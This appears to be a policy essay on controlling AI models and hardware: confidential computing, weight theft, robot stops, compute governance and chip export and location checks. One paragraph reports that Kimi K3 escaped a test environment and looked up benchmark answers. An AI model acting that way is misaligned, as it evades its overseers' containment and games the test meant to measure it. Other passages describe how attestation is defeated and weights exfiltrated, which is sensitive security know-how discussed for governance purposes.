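Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing a model that was better at hacking than any that already existed, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The release looks reasonable by that standard, because DeepSeek's open-weight model did better on the same test and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

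The standard has a weakness, though. An attacker who uses a closed model risks losing their account, and the developer may notice the attack in progress. An attacker who uses an equally capable open model faces neither risk, so that model can add to the danger even if more capable models exist. Moonshot replies that open models also help defenders, especially organisations with old software that outside experts seldom inspect.

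The original K3 remains available whatever Moonshot removes from later models. In the same government evaluation, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. TechInformed quotes the testers' conclusion that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

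### How encrypted memory can protect a closed model

A developer that wants to run a closed model on someone else's computer needs a way to keep the computer's owner from copying the weights. Chipmakers offer a partial solution called confidential computing. It creates a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's own operating system can't read. The process has four steps:

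1. The chips start in a protected mode and calculate a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded.
2. They sign the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into them.
3. The developer's server checks that the signature comes from genuine chips and that the fingerprint matches the approved software. This check is called remote attestation.
4. If both are correct, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the chips decrypt them inside the protected area.

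*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent hardware. The protected area covers the processor, the GPUs and the links between them, and keeps the host from reading the weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost no slowdown for one with 70 billion. The larger model slows less because the protection mainly affects data moving between the processor and the GPU, and a larger model spends more time calculating for each piece of data it receives.

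Attestation could also restore some of the developer's other powers. The approved software could include a filter for harmful requests, and the developer could issue keys that expire after a week, so that the customer would have to contact the developer regularly to keep using the model. Many customers who want a closed model on an air-gapped machine would find expiring keys unacceptable, because they would give the developer the off switch that the Department of War feared.

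The owner of the hardware can always stop the model by switching off the machine. Confidential computing isn't designed to prevent this, and *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to claims about a model's properties, excludes attacks that only interrupt service.

### What physical access can defeat

The protection is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's HBM, because decrypting them at every read would be too slow. The chip protects them there only by controlling which programs may read them. Reading HBM with a physical probe would be difficult because it is inside the GPU package, but the processor's ordinary memory is easier to reach.

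In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on that memory. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result, so they could gradually work out which result stood for which data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method works on several recent generations of the company's server processors.

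An attacker can use this method to recover the secret keys that sign attestation reports. The attacker can then send a developer a report that describes a protected machine, receive the decryption key and load the weights on an unprotected one. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also defeats attestation for NVIDIA GPUs, because GPU attestation relies on the processor's protected area.

TEE.fail, a physical attack on secure enclaves, is quick and cheap. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as taking three minutes, though the attacker must also have taken over the operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates 15 minutes and $1,000 of equipment, and concludes that the enclaves' security guarantee depends entirely on the data centre keeping intruders away from the hardware. As a partial remedy,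 Intel offers attestation that also identifies who controls the machine, so a developer can send weights only to operators it trusts.

Confidential computing is therefore most useful in a guarded data centre, where it protects a model from the host's software and most of the host's staff. It gives the least protection on a portable server or robot, because the owner can take the machine apart in private. A developer that puts a valuable closed model on such a machine has to trust the owner or accept that a determined owner may copy the weights.

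### How slow connections protect large models

A thief who can't reach the hardware has to send the weights out over the network. The time this takes is:

transfer time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

| Copied file | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 14 days |
| Kimi K3, compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight | 0.9 TB | 12 minutes | 8 days |
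| Robot model with 5 billion 4-bit weights | 2.5 GB | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |

A thief with a fast link could copy K3 within an hour. If the data centre limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copying takes two weeks, which gives staff time to notice it.

Such a limit is practical because text takes up far less data than weights. LMSYS reported 2,633 tokens per second per GPU for K3, so a rack of 72 GPUs would produce about 190,000 tokens per second, or about 6 megabits per second if each token takes 4 bytes. A real service needs a higher limit because the format used to send each token adds data, and images and video would need far more. But developers can keep the outgoing capacity of the machines that hold the weights thousands of times below the capacity of the links inside the building.

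The limit does not stop someone from carrying a model out on a solid-state drive, and K3 would fit on one the size of a matchbox. It also protects small models poorly, as the figures for the robot model show.

It also cannot prevent a rival from distilling a hosted model by collecting its answers. If the rival needed 800,000 examples, about as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and each were 20 KB, the set would be 16 GB, a hundredth the size of K3, and would look like ordinary customer traffic. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model this way on a large scale, according to Forkast. To detect distillation, the developer has to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, which it can do only if it can see how people use the model.

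### Why stopping a robot is harder than stopping its model

Ending a program on a server stops the model and usually harms nobody. Stopping the model that controls a robot can be more dangerous, because the robot still has weight and momentum, may be holding something hazardous such as a pan of hot oil, and may carry out movements it has already queued. Someone has to design a way to bring the robot to a safe state, and the right method depends on the robot.

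IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three kinds of stop. In category 0, the machine cuts power to the motors at once. In category 1, it stops under control and then cuts the power. In category 2, it stops under control and keeps the power on. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, and it requires the emergency stop to override everything else the machine is doing.

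These rules suit an arm bolted to the floor, which can use brakes to hold its joints without power. A humanoid needs power to stay upright. If its motors lose power, a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres hits the floor with about as much energy as a 10 kg weight dropped from almost 5 metres. A person who presses the button because the robot has trapped their hand could end up underneath it.

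A category 1 stop lets the humanoid kneel or sit before the power goes off. But the robot needs a working balance controller to do this, and a fault in that controller may be the reason someone pressed the button. Builders can reduce the problem by running the balance controller on a separate computer with its own power supply, adding brakes to the leg joints, and keeping people further away than the robot is tall, which is easy in a fenced part of a factory but impossible in a kitchen.

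Existing robot standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal-care robots, were mostly written for stable machines. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

### Remote access to robots

Someone who isn't near the robot may also need to stop it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires makers of autonomous mobile machines to let a supervisor remotely stop and restart the machines or move them to a safe position. The connection used for this can also give the maker or an intruder access to the robot.

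In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog sold by the Chinese company Unitree, contained a remote access service that the manual didn't mention. The service started automatically when the robot connected to the internet. Anyone with the right key could list the connected robots, look through their cameras and, if the owner had kept the default password, log in and control them. The researchers obtained the key and found that 1,919 robots had used the service, some at universities such as MIT and Princeton. Unitree described this as a security flaw in an outside company's service and shut the service down.

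Later that year, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. Such data helps makers detect worn motors and failing batteries across thousands of robots, but an owner who doesn't know about the connection can't judge whether that benefit is worth the risk.

Both cases also show that a model can run onboard while the robot still sends data elsewhere. An owner who wants privacy has to check the robot's network traffic or keep the robot offline. An offline robot gets no security fixes until someone installs them by hand.

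### The case for running models locally

A hosted service gives its developer a record of what people ask, including their medical worries, business plans and unpublished work. The developer may be unable to protect this record even if it wants to. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. When someone runs an open-weight model on an offline computer, any record of what they ask stays under their own control.

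Local users also don't depend on a company to keep offering a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers after many complained. A person with a downloaded model can keep using the same version for as long as the hardware works. This matters to a hospital or laboratory that has spent months testing one version and would have to repeat the tests if it changed.

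The broadest objection to central hosting is that it gives a few companies power over everyone who relies on them. They can decide which questions a model answers and which customers it serves, and they can change either without asking. A government that can put pressure on those companies gains some of the same power. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic saw its two limits as a safeguard against abuse by the state, while the department saw them as a private company's veto over military decisions. With an open-weight model, neither side could have imposed its terms on the other through the model's licence alone.

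Supporters of hosting can reply that someone must be able to act when a model turns out to be dangerous. A host can block a new kind of attack for every user within hours, which nobody can do for thousands of private copies. Local owners must also contain the model themselves. Constantin reports that in August 2026, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A small firm running the same model may have nobody watching for such behaviour.

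But these advantages help a host only if it uses them well. The 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents show that hosting a model does not guarantee control over it.

Confidential computing can give users of a hosted model some of the privacy of a local one, because even the host can't read their prompts. But if the approved software contains no filter, the host also can't notice when a customer is planning an attack. A filter inside the protected area could block such requests without showing anyone the rest of the conversation, but it would have to recognise misuse from a single conversation. An attacker who splits a job across many accounts would therefore be harder to catch than on a service where staff can compare accounts.

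## What governments can locate and restrict

A company can control a model only through its servers, accounts and contracts. Governments can also act on the hardware, which is much easier to find, count and withhold than a model file. How well this works depends on where the model runs.

### The case for regulating computing power

The standard argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers build AI from data, algorithms and computing power. Once data or algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and while one person uses its full capacity nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power a practical point of regulation:

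- Detectability: large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- Quantifiability: regulators can count chips and compare their speeds.
- Supply chain concentration: one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

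Some argue that rules on how people use AI aren't enough. A single copy of a model runs on little hardware, so regulators can't find every copy, and one copy could do great harm, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. They would also regulate development, because training needs far more chips.

The four properties hold to very different degrees for the three deployment forms.

| | 100 MW data centre | Deskside machine | Robot |
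|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, from permits, grid connections and satellite images | No, it draws about as much power as an electric heater | The robot is, but not which model controls it |
| Excludable | Yes, the host can close accounts at any time | Mainly at the sale | Mainly at the sale, unless the maker keeps remote access |
| Measurable | Yes, roughly | Each machine is, but not how many a person owns | Yes, but chip speed says little about the danger |
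| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with more than 100 MW existed in 2023, so a government could check every one. But finding a site doesn't reveal which models run there, and some operators could hide chips underground or inside other industrial buildings.

The concentration of suppliers helps governments restrict all three forms, because the same TSMC factories make chips for racks, deskside machines and robots. But it gives governments control only over new chips. After the sale, owners can resell a small machine or carry it across a border.

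Sastry and colleagues didn't expect chips outside data centres to be suitable for the most powerful models. Phones still aren't, but sixteen DGX Sparks can now run Kimi K3 on less than 4 kW. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation, partly to protect privacy, so they accept that governments won't control some of this hardware.

### What outsiders can measure at Horinger

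Huawei publishes little about its data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, but outsiders can still estimate its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 170 MW and provides as much computing as 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the United States.

Epoch AI identifies a data centre's cooling equipment in satellite images, then estimates how much power the computers inside use from a model of how much heat that equipment can remove. It converts power into computing capacity using company statements, the supply of chips and their efficiency. It believes Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the unit of capacity, which is a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed divided by the H100's.

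Judging by cooling equipment alone would overstate Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2's. Horinger has about 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because SpaceX's newer chips do about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per megawatt. The estimate therefore depends on knowing which chips are inside, which satellites cannot show. It is still fairly safe to conclude that Horinger has much less capacity. If Epoch AI had underestimated Horinger by a factor of 1.4 and overestimated Colossus 2 by the same factor, the Chinese site would still have less than 14% of the American site's capacity.

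Governments can't find a DGX Station or a single rack by looking for cooling equipment on roofs, because neither needs equipment large enough to stand out.

### Which machines export controls cover

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China mainly through a score called total processing performance:

score = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

In January 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began reviewing licence applications for chip exports to China case by case if the chips score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. It normally refuses licences for more powerful chips. The controls don't cover chips that score below 4,800 and aren't meant for data centres. The table applies the formula to machines from earlier sections.

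| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin GPU | 140,000 | 19,200 GB/s | Over both limits |
| DGX Station GPU | 60,000 | 7,100 GB/s | Over both limits |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| Jetson Thor | 4,100 | 273 GB/s | Apparently uncontrolled |
| DGX Spark | About 2,000 | 273 GB/s | Apparently uncontrolled |

The controls cover the DGX Station but not the Spark or the robot computer. They score each chip separately. Sixteen Sparks have a combined score of about 32,000, well above the limit for a single chip, and together they can run a model too large for a DGX Station.

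Nvidia's H200 chip is the most important exception. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that President Trump allowed its sale to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Measured in Epoch AI's unit, three million H200s would equal about 37 sites like Horinger.

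Chinese factories can't easily replace the missing chips, partly because they lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But NVIDIA's chips will also do nine times as much computing per gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, which would give it about as much HBM as NVIDIA, its chips would do only about a ninth as much computing as NVIDIA's.

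### Smuggling and rented chips

On December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, a claim he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives a timeline for one customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. NVIDIA later found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said NVIDIA follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

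Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many chips have reached China this way. The best-known allegation about quantity involves a different method. Huawei allegedly used front companies to order more than two million chips directly from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments, according to Reuters reporting recounted in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but only until someone unpacks the server and finds it.

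Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in another country without moving them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide. To enforce such rules, hosts have to check who their customers are, which is difficult when a customer can set up a company in a third country.

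### How signal delay can reveal a chip's location

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to tracking chips. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and a forger can fake them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute prefers to time a signal, in three steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message.
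2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Each extra millisecond of delay, whether from a slow router or a detour, adds 100 km to the radius of the area where the chip could be. The table shows the shortest possible round-trip times between some pairs of cities.

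| Cities | Distance | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Singapore and Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

A reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in Shenzhen, but not whether it is in Singapore or Malaysia. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the reply can't travel faster than light.

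A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one IAPS example, data sent from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Regulators could allow for typical delays, but a smuggler with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Regulators could instead assume that data travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no link can beat. In the institute's trials with real delays, chips that were where their owners claimed would then have failed the test quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

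The signature is also vulnerable because someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. An accomplice in Singapore could then use the key to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, and their method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

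IAPS puts the cost of a software-only system at under $1 million for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, is more cautious, expecting the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and arguing that supporters have paid too little attention to the system's weaknesses. It recommends a central system run by a trusted third party, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Signal delay seems most realistic as a cheap way to decide which sites to inspect.

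### Location checks in law and in products

The House text of the annual defence bill, dated December 8, 2026, contains three export control bills that Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where their exported chips are. The bills had been in preparation for months, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) links their sudden progress to criticism of Huang from both parties.

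The Chip Security Act lets companies choose how to verify where their chips are. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, says they could use periodic on-site audits for data centres with no outside connection. The group also quotes a passage that bars the act from requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. The act would therefore help the government find a smuggled chip but not disable it.

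The chip industry's main trade group called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said staff at NVIDIA, a member of the group, had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't comment on his account. Engineers have also demonstrated signal-delay checks on H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

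NVIDIA already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for government audits. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use it. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, about as many as two and a half 100 MW sites would hold.

Location checks suit machines that stay in one place. The owner of a DGX Station may have good reasons to take it to a mine or a ship, and a machine without a network connection can't respond to a landmark server. An auditor can confirm that the machine is in the right place during a visit, but the owner could move it the next day.

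### The objection that control will leak

Critics of this kind of regulation can accept the points above about large data centres and still argue that it will fail. Export controls on chips can't recall published weights, and the hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps shrinking, so a model that once needed a rack eventually runs on machines nobody tracks. Compression, distillation and training over the internet weaken the controls further.

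Sastry and colleagues anticipated most of this. They list algorithmic progress, evasion and small models with dangerous skills among the limits of their approach, and expect it to work less well for small deployments when weights are freely available.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has already built Firefox attacks from published security fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each in Epoch AI's October 2026 test. At Runpod's price, that would rent a server with eight B300s for about 14 hours. An attacker on that budget doesn't need a large site, and their use of the server would look like any other customer's.

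The test was easier than finding an unknown flaw, since a fix shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 was also well behind the best closed models of its time. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But users don't install updates immediately, so an attacker who can exploit a flaw as soon as the fix is public doesn't need to find new ones. Software companies can respond by delivering fixes to users before or when they publish the code.

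Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai saw the risk itself and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. At 4.25 bits per weight, it takes up 170 GB and fits in the fast memory of one DGX Station.

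### How much the replies are worth

Supporters of regulation through computing power have three main replies, of unequal strength.

Training is the stage governments can restrict most effectively, because training a model to match K3 would take a whole Vera Rubin rack years, and training over the internet still works only on a much smaller scale. A government that can see and restrict large sites can therefore influence who trains the next generation of models. It can't influence what a developer in another country does with a finished model, so the United States can slow Chinese developers down but can't stop them from publishing their models.

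Serving a model to many people also takes a lot of hardware, which limits a company with 100 million users more than it limits a criminal group or a small state. An attacker who wanted to run 10,000 agents on K3, each with a long working history, would need three Vera Rubin racks, since one rack has room for the caches of about 4,900 such agents. The three racks would draw less than 0.7 MW, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial area. But the attacker would still have to obtain about $15 million of controlled equipment that weighs more than five tonnes and needs liquid cooling. At this scale, controls on sales matter much more than satellite images.

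The last reply is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by several months, which gives defenders time to prepare. How much that time helps depends on the danger. A browser company can fix a flaw within days once a closed model has found it. Z.ai's public list records 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. A hospital may never get a fix for equipment whose supplier has gone out of business. For biological threats, a few months is too short to develop and stockpile most vaccines. The lag also helps only if the people with early access to closed models use them for defence and share what they find.

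Regulating large sites is therefore a reasonable way to influence what the most capable models can do and who gets them first. It does little about models that anyone can already download, so governments have to rely on better defences and on catching people who misuse those models.

### What different laws attach to

A law has to specify which event triggers its duties, such as the sale of a chip, the training of a model or the sale of a robot. The choice of event determines which forms of deployment the law covers.

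| Rule | What triggers it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, AI Overwatch Act | Sale of a powerful chip abroad | Data centres and the DGX Station, but not the DGX Spark or Thor |
| Chip Security Act | Export of a controlled chip | The same machines, for as long as the duty to check lasts |
| US remote access rules | Renting out chips | Hosted models, including those that control robots |
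| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer, wherever the model runs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, wherever the model runs |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Sale of a machine in the EU | Robots, whether the model runs onboard or remotely |

As of December 2026, the US measures closest to becoming law apply to hardware, while EU rules apply mostly to models and products as they enter the EU market. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

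Training K3 took an estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for extra duties but only about a fifth of California's threshold. The EU rules require developers of models above the threshold to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights.

But the duties stay with the developer. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the changes use more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that. Anyone who removes them and runs the model on their own server could still break criminal law, but has none of the developer's duties.

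The United States briefly had a rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, that controlled the export of model weights themselves. It covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. It exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

Product laws can address robot hazards that computing thresholds miss. A robot model with 5 billion parameters falls far below every threshold in the table, but the robot it controls can still crush someone's hand. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers that danger directly. It covers the model only as part of the machine, so it has no effect on a model that someone downloads and runs on a home-made arm.

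### Seizures, votes and attacks

A large data centre can't be moved out of the country whose laws it is under, and that country's government can order the operator to shut it down, cut off its electricity or send in the police. Building it underground doesn't necessarily prevent this. In 2019, more than 600 German police officers took part in an operation against CyberBunker, a data centre that hosted illegal online markets from a former NATO bunker, and seized hundreds of servers.

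Local politics can also block a site before it opens. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a design that needed less water. Local votes can delay or move a site, but they give voters no say over the model, which can run elsewhere and still serve them.

The visibility that helps regulators find data centres also helps attackers. In 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who had tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He received a ten-year prison sentence. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

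A portable machine is much harder to find than a data centre, and its operator can move it before an attack, but a thief can also carry it away. Large operators protect themselves mainly by keeping copies of their models at several sites. Copying a model over a fast link takes only minutes, so destroying a data centre seldom destroys the model, though it does remove capacity to run it for users. Replacing that capacity takes years if the operator has to wait for electrical transformers and a new grid connection.
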